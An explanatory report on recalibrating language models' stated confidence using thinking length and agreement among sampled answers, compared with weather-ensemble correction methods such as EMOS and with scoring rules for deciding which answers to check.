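# Recalibrating language model confidence by thinking length and sampling disagreement

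## What does it mean to recalibrate a language model's confidence?

Recalibration is a statistical correction to the probability a language model gives that its answer is right. This probability is often off in a consistent way. For instance, it may be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Someone with many such probabilities and a record of which answers were right can fit a rule that converts a raw probability into a better one.

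Recalibration is older than language models. Weather services run a forecast many times from slightly different starting points, then correct the regular errors in the resulting collection of forecasts (an ensemble). Their corrections depend on how far ahead the forecast is and how much the runs disagree. Recent language models have rough counterparts to both quantities, because they "think" for varying lengths of time and can give different answers when run repeatedly on the same question. The open question is whether corrections to a model's confidence should also depend on its thinking length and the disagreement among its answers.

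### Reasoning traces, budgets and repeated samples

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The length of the trace is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

How much a model thinks can refer to its thinking budget or its trace length. The thinking budget is the limit or effort level that a user or developer chooses in advance. Trace length is the number of reasoning tokens the model produces for one answer. Anthropic's Claude 4 models took a budget in tokens, which Anthropic's *extended thinking* guide describes as a maximum that the model may leave partly unused, especially above 32,000 tokens. More recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 reject a fixed token budget and accept only an effort level, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking* page. OpenAI's developer reference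 lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has four, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Trace length still varies between requests at the same effort level. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the user sets the effort, while the model determines whether to think at all and for how long.

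A higher thinking budget could raise accuracy on every question, while at any one budget the longest traces could come from the hardest questions, where accuracy is lowest. Accuracy would then rise with budget but fall with length, and a correction that used one in place of the other would move confidence in the wrong direction.

Sampling a model repeatedly is like running a weather ensemble. A model normally draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can produce different traces and different answers. Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer, so low agreement means a wide spread. If 14 of 20 samples give the same year for a treaty, agreement is 70%.

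### Where a confidence figure comes from

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train reasoning models to report their confidence, lists four sources of confidence estimates that researchers use: token probabilities, consistency across samples, probes of the model's internal state, and confidence the model states in words or numbers. Developers of closed models don't give outsiders the internal access that probes need, which leaves three candidates for an ordinary user.

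Stated confidence is the easiest to get, since the user only has to ask for it. The model can give it as a percentage or as a phrase, which then has to be converted to a number. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", spaced evenly between 0 and 1, so "somewhat high" counted as 0.67, though a model's use of the phrase may not match that number.

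Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each token it might write next. They take little extra compute to obtain, but they measure how likely the next token is, not whether the answer is true. After a trace that concludes "so the answer is 42", the token "42" is close to certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. Closed reasoning models also may not supply token probabilities. The OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", which users of the GPT-5 series received. A reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one user did obtain token probabilities from GPT-5.1, but with reasoning effort set to "none", which removes the thinking this report is about.

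Anyone who can ask a model the same question several times can measure agreement among its answers, but doing so can be expensive. Gemini 4 Neon at its highest effort costs $6.44 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, so ten samples of one such task would cost about $64. A user of a closed model can therefore rely on having stated confidence, and can add agreement when the stakes justify the expense. Trace length adds almost no cost, but it has to come from the provider's token count. For Claude 4 models, Anthropic returns a summary of the thinking instead of the trace itself, so users can't judge the trace's length from the visible text.

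Finlay and colleagues also point out that confidence before thinking and confidence after thinking are estimates of different things. Before thinking, the target is P(correct | *x*), the chance that the model will solve question *x*. Afterwards it is P(correct | *x*, *z*, *ŷ*), the chance that the particular answer *ŷ* is right, given the question and the trace *z*. If a model solves a question in six tries out of ten, the right figure beforehand is 60% every time. Afterwards, the ideal figure would be near 100% for the six correct answers and near 0% for the four wrong ones. A correction for trace length can only apply to the later figure, because the trace does not exist until the model has finished thinking, whereas the budget is available from the start.

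### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration means that confidence matches how often answers are right, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well a signal ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the numbers it assigns. A signal can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it assigns 60% confidence to every answer, its calibration is perfect, but it has no discrimination because right and wrong answers get the same figure. Finlay and colleagues warn that a model that always reports its average accuracy looks well calibrated but is uninformative. Now suppose the model assigns 99% to each of the 60 right answers and 95% to each of the 40 wrong ones. Its discrimination is perfect, and a user who rejected every answer below 97% would make no mistakes. But its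 calibration is very poor, because the answers at 95% are never right.

Recalibration can fix the model that reports 99% and 95%, because its scores already rank the answers correctly and only their values need to change. It can't improve the model that always reports 60% unless it uses additional information about each answer.

### How far off the figures are

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied by question set. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the American law school entrance test, where their accuracy averaged 58.6%. Nearly all of them were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

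LifeEval is a test that varies difficulty while keeping the kind of question the same. The model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. With a margin of one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. As the margin widened, the gap shrank and then reversed, with stated confidence falling below the real probability.

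Michael and colleagues cite a simple explanation from research on people, who show the same pattern. Difficulty affects accuracy more than it affects confidence, so confidence falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones. If this is right, subtracting nine points from the confidence of every answer would worsen calibration on easy questions. But the pattern was weaker in reasoning models, which matter most here. In a regression of overconfidence on difficulty in LifeEval, the average slope was 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others. All eleven are at least a generation behind current models.

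Part of the excess confidence seems to come from instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after this tuning. It raised accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam by 3.7 points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. The models also gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message, by an average of 16 to 27 points depending on how the researchers asked. The models were small by present standards, but the result suggests that a raw confidence figure depends on the wording of the request as well as on the answer.

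The most telling public figures on the leading models of late 2026 concern guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that allows a model to decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the benchmark's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong, partial and unattempted ones. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

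These are shares of the questions a model failed, not of all questions. Carbon got 58% right, so its 11% comes to about 5% of the whole test. For Opus 5.5, the published net score of 48 (the share right minus the share wrong) and the 50% rate together imply about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus 5.5 gave more correct answers than Carbon but more than three times as many false ones, and a reader who sees only the answers cannot tell them apart. A trustworthy confidence figure would let that reader set the guesses aside. These results show how many wrong answers such a figure would need to flag, but a high rate does not prove that a model's stated confidence is bad, because the benchmark does not ask for probabilities.

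The rate of guessing may also depend on effort. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Carbon at medium effort, and in October it reported 11% at high effort. The firm may have taken the two measurements at different times, so the comparison is only suggestive. If the difference holds, raising the thinking budget from medium to high nearly triples the rate of guessing.

### Corrections that ignore length and spread

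A recalibration map is a function that takes a raw confidence and returns a corrected one. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two standard forms, temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Both start from logits, the raw scores that a model computes for each option before turning them into probabilities.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number *T* before the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1: *c* = softmax(*z*/*T*). A *T* above 1 lowers confidence towards an even split. With two possible outcomes, right and wrong, a *T* of 2 takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 3 to 1, which is 75%. Similarly, 80% becomes 67%, and 50% stays the same.

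Platt scaling fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, in the formula *c* = σ(*a*·*z̄* + *b*), where *z̄* is the average logit of the tokens in the answer and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor *a* stretches or compresses the scale. The constant *b* shifts it, so Platt scaling can also correct a model that is right less than half the time when its confidence is 50%. Either form works on stated confidence if the user first converts the percentage into the logarithm of its odds.

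The analyst finds *T*, or *a* and *b*, by taking graded answers that were not used to train the model and choosing the values that make the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. Hao and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on half of a multiple-choice exam and tested it on the other half. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 18.3 points to 9.0. Temperature scaling reduced the gap much more on an image classifier, from 26.2 points to 3.0. Both halves of each test held the same kind of question, so neither result shows how well the correction works on a different subject.

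If *a* is positive, both maps turn a higher raw confidence into a higher corrected one, so the order of the answers stays the same and discrimination doesn't change.

### The case for a conditional correction

A model that gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 of them right is perfectly calibrated by the definition above. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling have nothing to correct, because any map that uses only the stated confidence must return the same number for all 1,000 answers, and the best number is 80%.

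When the answers are sorted by trace length, 460 of the 500 with short traces are right (92%), compared with 340 of the 500 with long traces (68%). The stated 80% is therefore 12 points too low for short traces and 12 points too high for long ones, and these errors cancel in the total. A conditional correction, which uses trace length along with the stated figure, would return 92% for short traces and 68% for long ones. It would be calibrated in each half and would also discriminate, which the original figure did not.

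Confidence that depends on trace length helps a user decide which answers to check. Suppose a user wants a person to check any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. If every answer has 80% confidence, nobody checks anything and all 200 errors go through. If confidence depends on trace length, a person checks the 500 long-trace answers, which contain 160 of the 200 errors. Checking 500 answers at random would catch about 100 errors.

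The correction in this example could use agreement among sampled answers instead of trace length, or use both. Weather services routinely fit conditional corrections like this. For example, ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) sets the width of a forecast distribution partly by how much the ensemble's members differ. The example assumes that trace length provides information that the model's stated confidence lacks. If the model had already given 92% for the answers with short traces and 68% for the others, trace length would have added nothing.

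## How do weather services correct their ensemble forecasts?

Weather services correct an ensemble forecast by fitting a regression to recent forecasts and the weather that followed. The regression shifts the forecast to remove its usual bias and sets the width of the range of likely outcomes, partly from how much the ensemble's members disagree. Services normally fit a separate regression for each lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made).

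### Why services run many forecasts

A weather model calculates how the atmosphere will change from an estimate of its current state. The estimate always contains errors, because instruments are imperfect and don't cover the whole atmosphere. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so a small error at the start can become a large one within days. Forecasters can't tell from a single forecast whether this has happened.

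A service can test how much small errors in its starting estimate affect the forecast by altering the estimate slightly and running the model again. An ensemble typically has 5 to 50 of these runs, called members. If the members still resemble each other after three days, small errors at the start made little difference, but if they have drifted far apart, any single member is unreliable. Some services also vary the model itself because, as Roulston (2005) notes, model errors can contribute significantly to forecast errors.

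### How much the members should differ

In an ideal ensemble, the real weather would look like one more member. Grimit and Mass (2004), in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*, simulated this situation by drawing *M* members and the observed value from the same normal distribution. If the distribution's variance is σ², the squared distance between the observed value and the centre averages σ². The squared distance between the mean of the members and the centre averages σ²/*M*. The two deviations are independent, so the squared error of the ensemble mean averages

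σ² + σ²/*M* = ((*M* + 1)/*M*) · σ².

The variance among the members also averages σ² if the calculation divides by *M* − 1. So in a reliable ensemble, the squared error of the ensemble mean averages (*M* + 1)/*M* times the ensemble variance. This factor is 1.2 for 5 members and 1.02 for 50.

Real ensembles often miss this benchmark by a wide margin. *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2005) examines two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000. The forecasts came from a University of Washington ensemble that ran one weather model from five estimates of the atmosphere. For surface temperature, the root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean was 3.18 °C, so the mean squared error was 10.1. The gap between the highest and lowest members averaged 2.55 °C, which implies a variance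 of about 1.2 if the members are normally distributed. The squared error was roughly 8 times the variance, compared with the benchmark of 1.2 times. Correcting each member's bias left the ratio near 8.

A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Five members divide the temperature scale into six intervals, and the observed temperature should be equally likely to fall in each. Four of these intervals lie between the lowest and highest members, so the ensemble's range should contain the observed temperature 66.7% of the time, but it did so only 28.7% of the time.

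Most raw ensembles are underdispersed, meaning that their members differ less from one another than they do from the truth. *Rapid adjustment and post-processing of temperature forecast trajectories* (Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Lenkoski, 2019) attributes this to sources of uncertainty that the spread does not cover. For example, if every member uses the same model, an error in that model can shift all their forecasts in the same direction without increasing the spread.

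### When disagreement predicts error

An ensemble can be too narrow on average and still be useful if its spread is larger on days when its errors are larger, a tendency called the spread-skill relationship. In *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, Whitaker and Loughe (1998) examined this relationship in operational forecasts from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. They pointed out that the correlation between spread and skill need not be high even for a perfect ensemble.

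The Glossary of Meteorology's *Spread skill correlation* explains that an ensemble's spread estimates the expected error, not the error in a particular case. Suppose a perfectly reliable ensemble has a standard deviation of 2 °C every day. By chance, its errors will still range from almost nothing to 4 °C or more. Because the spread is always the same, it cannot be used to tell the good forecasts from the bad ones.

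Spread has more predictive value when it varies more from day to day. Grimit and Mass describe this variation with β, the standard deviation of the logarithm of the spread. In their idealised model, the correlation between spread and absolute error for a large ensemble works out as

ρ = √(2/π) · √[(1 − e^(−β²)) / (1 − (2/π) · e^(−β²))].

The correlation is zero when β is zero and rises toward √(2/π), about 0.80, as β grows. Grimit and Mass give 0.3 to 0.5 as the typical range of β in real ensembles. For that range, the formula gives correlations between 0.36 and 0.53, even though the simulated ensemble has no flaws. A correlation of 0.4 therefore does not prove that an ensemble's spread is badly wrong.

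Gneiting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between ensemble variance and squared error in individual forecasts of sea-level pressure. When they averaged both quantities over the region for each day, the correlation rose to 0.52, presumably because averaging removes some of the chance variation.

Whitaker and Loughe also concluded that spread is most likely to be useful when it is unusually large or small for the location. When spread is ordinary, the best estimate of the error is close to the long-run average, which a forecaster knows without an ensemble. Consistent with the theory, they found a stronger relationship between spread and error in places where spread varied more. However, NOAA's *The relationship between spread and skill in the operational NCEP ensemble forecasts* describes the evidence as two winters of predictions, too few for a detailed analysis of why spread varies.

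The best measure of spread depends on what the user wants to predict. Variance suits a quantity such as temperature, but some users only care whether the forecast falls in the right category. Grimit and Mass simulated this case with a perfect 50-member ensemble and ten equally likely categories. They used several measures of spread to predict whether the forecast category would be correct, and compared each with a baseline that always predicted the average success rate. Variance reduced the Brier score (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome) by 2.5%, while the share of members in the most popular category reduced it by 10.3%.

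That share is the same quantity as agreement among a language model's answers. Grimit and Mass warn that it works less well in small ensembles, where it can take only a few values. With five members, the share must be a multiple of 20%.

### From model output statistics to EMOS

Weather services began by statistically correcting single forecasts. In January 1972, the US National Meteorological Center replaced a rain forecast based on its forecasters' judgement with a statistical one, according to Dallavalle (2020), a retired supervisory meteorologist. The new forecast was the first nationwide product of model output statistics (MOS), a method that Bob Glahn and Dale Lowry defined in a paper that December.

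Model output statistics (MOS) is essentially multiple linear regression, as University of Maryland course notes explain. It predicts the weather observed at a particular place from variables in the weather model's forecast, such as temperature and humidity. If a model is regularly 2 °C too cold at an airport, the fitted equation adds 2 °C.

An ordinary regression also provides a measure of uncertainty, namely the typical size of its past errors. But this measure is the same every day, whether the ensemble's members agree or not. Gneiting and colleagues proposed EMOS, the ensemble version of MOS, to make the uncertainty depend on the spread. In its simplest form, EMOS gives the future temperature *Y* a normal distribution:

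*Y* ~ N(*a* + *b* · *X̄*, *c* + *d* · *S*²).

Here *X̄* is the mean of the ensemble and *S*² is its variance. The coefficients *a* and *b* correct the centre of the forecast. The coefficient *c* sets a constant level of uncertainty, and *d* determines how much the ensemble's variance adds to it. Neither *c* nor *d* can be negative. If spread is unrelated to error in the training data, the fitted *d* is close to zero and EMOS gives every forecast nearly the same width.

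The version with a single *b* suits ensembles whose members are statistically interchangeable. The five Washington members came from distinct sources, so Gneiting and colleagues gave each its own weight. Using only the ensemble mean made their scores up to 7% worse.

Suppose a service has fitted *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.9, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1.5, and the ensemble mean for tomorrow is 10 °C. The corrected mean is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 °C. A grower wants to know the chance that the temperature will be below 7 °C, which is 2.5 °C below the corrected mean.

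If the members agree closely and their variance is 1, the corrected variance is 1 + 1.5 × 1 = 2.5, and the standard deviation is 1.58 °C. The 7 °C threshold is then 1.58 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of a temperature below it is about 6%. If the members disagree more and their variance is 4, the corrected variance is 1 + 1.5 × 4 = 7, and the standard deviation is 2.65 °C. The threshold is then 0.94 standard deviations below the mean, and the chance is about 17%.

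The ensemble mean is 10 °C in both cases, but the risk is three times as high when the members disagree more. A correction with a constant variance of 4.75, halfway between 2.5 and 7, would give a risk of about 13% in both cases. Without correction, normal distributions with the ensemble's own mean and variance would give 0.1% when the members agree more and 7% when they agree less. A grower who acts when the risk exceeds 10% would protect the crop only on the uncertain day with EMOS, on both days with the constant correction, and on neither with the raw ensemble.

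### Fitting the coefficients

Gneiting and colleagues chose the coefficients that gave the lowest average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on recent forecasts. For a forecast distribution *F* and an observed value *y*, the score is

CRPS(*F*, *y*) = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1{*t* ≥ *y*})² d*t*.

*F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be no higher than *t*. 1{*t* ≥ *y*} is 1 if the observed temperature was no higher than *t*, and 0 otherwise. The formula squares the difference between the two at every threshold *t* and adds up the results, so it amounts to a Brier score summed over all thresholds. Lower scores are better. The score has the same unit as the forecast and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

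For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has an exact solution that a computer can evaluate quickly:

CRPS = σ · {*z* · [2Φ(*z*) − 1] + 2φ(*z*) − 1/√π}, with *z* = (*y* − μ)/σ.

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal distribution. For the two corrected forecasts above, the formula gives the narrow one a score of 0.37 and the wide one 0.62 if the temperature turns out to be 9.5 °C. If it falls to 5 °C, the scores are 3.61 and 3.10. Fitting by CRPS therefore favours a narrow forecast only if it is close to the outcome often enough.

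Maximum likelihood, the traditional alternative to CRPS fitting, penalises large errors more heavily and tends to produce forecasts that are too wide. On the Washington temperature data, its intervals were 9% wider than those from CRPS fitting and contained the observed temperature 72.7% of the time, against a target of 66.7%.

Gneiting and colleagues refitted the coefficients for each forecast day, using the 40 most recent days with data. Their pressure forecasts had clearly larger errors when they used fewer than 30 days. Errors also rose slowly beyond 45 days, presumably because the weather model's biases change with the season. The results on 39 test days were as follows.

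| Forecast | Truth inside the 66.7% interval | Average width of interval | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.55 °C | 2.07 |
| Temperature, EMOS | 68.6% | 5.43 °C | 1.61 |
| Pressure, raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 mb | 1.61 |
| Pressure, EMOS | 65.9% | 4.71 mb | 1.39 |

EMOS brought coverage close to its target for both temperature and pressure. For temperature, it did this by more than doubling the average width of the interval. For pressure, the corrected interval was narrower than the ensemble's range in 28% of forecasts.

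These results are weaker evidence for using spread than they might appear. In the pressure forecasts, the fitted *d* was mostly negligible, so almost all the improvement came from the corrected mean and from *c*. A variant of EMOS that allowed no negative member weights had a nonzero *d* on most days, yet its CRPS was nearly identical, at 1.389 compared with 1.393. The ensemble's distribution had to be widened, but on those days it mattered little whether the width varied with the spread.

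Correcting an ensemble's average spread can discard useful information. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra River. Post-processing matched the average spread to the average error but lost potential information in how the spread varied. A correction can therefore match spread to error on average without making full use of the ensemble.

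### A separate fit for each lead time

*Combining low-dimensional ensemble postprocessing with reordering methods* (Schefzik, 2015) explains that standard EMOS fits a separate distribution for each weather quantity, location and lead time. It has no term for lead time, so a service that wants forecasts for 12 and 36 hours ahead fits the coefficients twice. The bias, the baseline uncertainty and the weight given to the ensemble spread can therefore change with lead time in any pattern.

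Schuhen and colleagues used this approach on the British Met Office's 12-member ensemble, which forecast hourly temperatures up to 36 hours ahead, four times a day. They fitted four coefficients separately for each combination of 36 lead times, four daily runs and 150 weather stations, giving 21,600 sets, each based on about 40 past cases. The average CRPS over 18 months of test data fell from 0.718 to 0.555 for forecasts up to 12 hours ahead, from 0.741 to 0.596 for 13 to 24 hours, and from 0.792 to 0.636 for 25 to 36 hours.

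The improvement was about 20% or slightly more in each range. The study did not test a single fit for all lead times, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from fitting them separately. It did compare separate fits for each station with a regional fit that pooled the stations' data. The station fits were much better, even though each used far fewer cases.

### AI weather models need correcting too

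Many recent weather models are neural networks trained on past weather. They run much faster than models based on physical equations, and some are at least as accurate, but they still make systematic errors.

Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, tested a correction system on AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology already used the system for physical models, and they kept all its settings. The system first removes bias at each location and lead time, based on the previous 30 days. It then groups past probabilities into seven bins, compares each bin's average probability with how often the event happened, and joins the results into a correction curve. Each lead time has its own curves.

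The corrections improved AIFS about as much as they improved the physical models. In some cases they added more than a day of skill, so a corrected four-day forecast could be as accurate as a raw three-day one. Some bias remained and changed with lead time, even though the system corrected each lead time separately. Trotta and colleagues suggest this is because a ten-day forecast has to rely on corrections that will be at least ten days old when the weather arrives.

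The version of AIFS in that study produces a single forecast, so the study did not test spread. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, tested three wholly or partly AI-based ensembles: GenCast, NeuralGCM and AIFS-ENS. The ensembles' ranges were generally too narrow, and coverage was worse in extreme weather. EMOS generally improved calibration.

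Asch and colleagues got closer to the target with a method that widens the forecast range after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success, separately for every lead time. The method improved coverage of extreme rain only marginally. They also note that a larger ensemble would not solve the problem, because even an infinite one would reproduce the model's structural errors.

Kurki, Cabrera and Karanko (2025) tested lead time more directly in *Probability calibration for precipitation nowcasting*, a study of short-range rain forecasts. They tried several corrections on a neural network that gives probabilities for 12 ranges of rainfall, and measured the average gap between probability and observed frequency over a series of rainfall thresholds.

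| Correction | Uses lead time? | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.079 |
| Temperature scaling | No | 0.080 |
| Local temperature scaling | No | 0.096 |
| Local temperature scaling | Yes | 0.082 |
| Selective scaling | Yes | 0.060 |

Ordinary temperature scaling, which uses one number for all forecasts, did not help. Local temperature scaling uses a small network to choose a different number for each point on the map. Selective scaling uses a classifier to identify forecasts that are probably wrong and reduces confidence only in those. It cut the calibration error by 23.5% when lead time was included as an input.

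Kurki and colleagues report no version of selective scaling without lead time, so we can't tell how much of that reduction comes from lead time. Only local scaling can be compared directly with and without it. Adding lead time reduced local scaling's error from 0.096 to 0.082, which was still slightly worse than no correction. The choice of correction mattered more than the addition of lead time.

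### How far the comparison with language models goes

One can apply the weather method to a language model by treating each sampled reasoning chain as an ensemble member, thinking length as lead time, and a graded answer as a weather observation. In a reliable ensemble, the right answer would behave like one more sample, so an answer given by 70% of a large number of samples would be right about 70% of the time. If answers with 70% agreement are right only 50% of the time, the samples are underdispersed.

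The match between thinking length and lead time is the weakest part of this comparison. A forecaster knows the lead time before the weather model runs, and it stays fixed, whereas trace length is determined during the language model's run. A long lead time makes a forecast harder, while a long trace may be a sign that the question is hard. The thinking budget is known in advance, like lead time, but a higher budget is meant to improve answers, and forecasts generally get worse as lead time increases.

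Language model samples also vary for a different reason than weather ensemble members do. Weather members start from different estimates of the atmosphere, so their spread reflects uncertainty about its current state. Samples from a language model start from the same question and use the same weights. They differ only because the model draws its tokens at random, and changing the sampling settings can make them more or less varied without changing what the model has learned. Something false that the model has learned can affect every sample, much as an error in a weather model can affect every member. Meteorologists responded to model error by combining different models, and the nearest equivalent would be to ask several language models the same question.

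Graded answers are also harder to collect than weather observations. A weather station records the temperature every day, so a service soon has 40 recent cases for the same place and lead time. Questions put to a language model seldom repeat, and someone has to check which answers were right. Anyone fitting a correction for a language model therefore has to pool different questions, although in the British temperature forecasts, pooling different stations gave much worse results than fitting each station separately.

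## Which scores matter when confidence guides safety decisions?

The most useful scores for safety decisions measure calibration near the confidence level where a decision changes, and the expected loss from those decisions. The usual scores average over all answers, so they can look good even when users who rely on the model's confidence make serious mistakes.

### When an answer is worth checking

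Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule to decide when a forecast justifies precautions. In *Predictability and economic value*, Richardson considers a user who can either pay a cost *C* for protection or do nothing and lose *L* if bad weather arrives. If the chance of bad weather is *q*, doing nothing costs *qL* on average, so protection is cheaper when *q* is greater than *C*/*L*. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the possible loss. The user should take it whenever the chance of bad weather exceeds 10%, even if the weather will probably be fine.

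For a language model, the bad event is a wrong answer and the precaution is a check. A user should check an answer when its chance of error exceeds the cost of checking divided by the loss from an error. If a check costs 1 and a missed error causes a loss of 50, the threshold is 2%, so only answers with at least 98% confidence should go unchecked.

Suppose checking an answer costs 1 unit and an unchecked wrong answer costs 50. A model states 99% confidence in 1,000 answers but is right 95% of the time. At the stated 1% chance of error, skipping a check has an expected cost of only 0.5, so the user skips them all. About 50 answers are wrong, which costs about 2,500, while checking all 1,000 would have cost 1,000. The same four-point error would be harmless if the model had stated 60% confidence and been right 56% of the time, because the user would have checked every answer anyway.

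A threshold of 2% is not unusual. Richardson cites cost-loss ratios of 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Language models are also often overconfident. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) asked models to fill gaps in equational proofs and report their confidence. Many were so overconfident that a simple confidence threshold would be unreliable.

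The rule above assumes a check catches every error. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose the reviewer is wrong in 2% of cases, whether or not the model was right, and each of these mistakes also costs 50. Each check then costs 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2, and the threshold doubles to 4%.

Some users can check only a fixed number of answers. They should check those where the expected benefit is largest. If every check takes the same effort and every error does the same damage, those are the answers most likely to be wrong, so only the ranking matters. A user who has to decide how many answers to check also needs accurate probabilities.

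A developer can also tell the model how serious an error would be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes tests that state a confidence target, such as 90%, and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, the break-even penalty for a target *t* is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 point at 50% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for a 75% target, but the formula gives 3.) But models may not act on such instructions. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tested when models pass a decision to a person, found that telling them how serious an error would be had an effect only with extended thinking.

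### Four common scores

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

If an answer's real chance of being right is *q* and the stated confidence is *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The second term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the real chance. Scores with this property are called proper. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) consider this property critically important in *Forecaster's Dilemma* because it encourages honest forecasts.

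The log score is also proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

Log score = −(1/*N*) Σ [*yᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *pᵢ*)].

The log score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer's log score rises from 2.3 at 90% confidence to 4.6 at 99%, while its Brier score rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. At 100% confidence the log score of a wrong answer is infinite, so one grading mistake can make the average for a whole test infinite.

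Both scores can understate a harmful error. For the 1,000 answers above, stating 99% instead of the correct 95% makes the user's expected cost two and a half times as high. The expected Brier score worsens by only about 3%, from 0.0475 to 0.0491, and the log score by 21%, from 0.199 to 0.240.

The Brier score changes so little because it gives equal weight to every possible threshold. Palmer and Richardson explain that the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always forecasting the average frequency, equals the average value of a forecast to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Stating a 1% chance of error when the real chance is 5% misleads only users with thresholds between 1% and 5%. Those thresholds make up only 4% of the range, but many safety decisions may use them.

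Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. An analyst sorts answers into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (*n_b*/*N*) · |acc(*b*) − conf(*b*)|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in bin *b*, and acc(*b*) and conf(*b*) are their accuracy and average confidence. ECE ignores how informative the confidence is, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that uninformative forecasts can easily be reliable. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin.

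ECE is also hard to estimate. Suppose a bin holds 25 answers, each with a stated and real 80% chance of being correct. The share that are correct will differ from 80% by about 6 points on average, just by chance, so a perfectly calibrated model will appear miscalibrated. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) write in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that the usual estimates of ECE are unstable and biased, and that no estimator can fully solve the problem.

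AUROC measures discrimination. It compares every right answer *i* with every wrong answer *j*:

AUROC = P(*sᵢ* > *sⱼ*) + ½ P(*sᵢ* = *sⱼ*),

where *s* is the confidence or any other signal. Only the ranking counts. The earlier model that gave 99% to right answers and 95% to wrong ones has a perfect AUROC of 1 despite its poor calibration. AUROC also covers the whole ranking, while a user with a 2% threshold depends mainly on the answers near the top.

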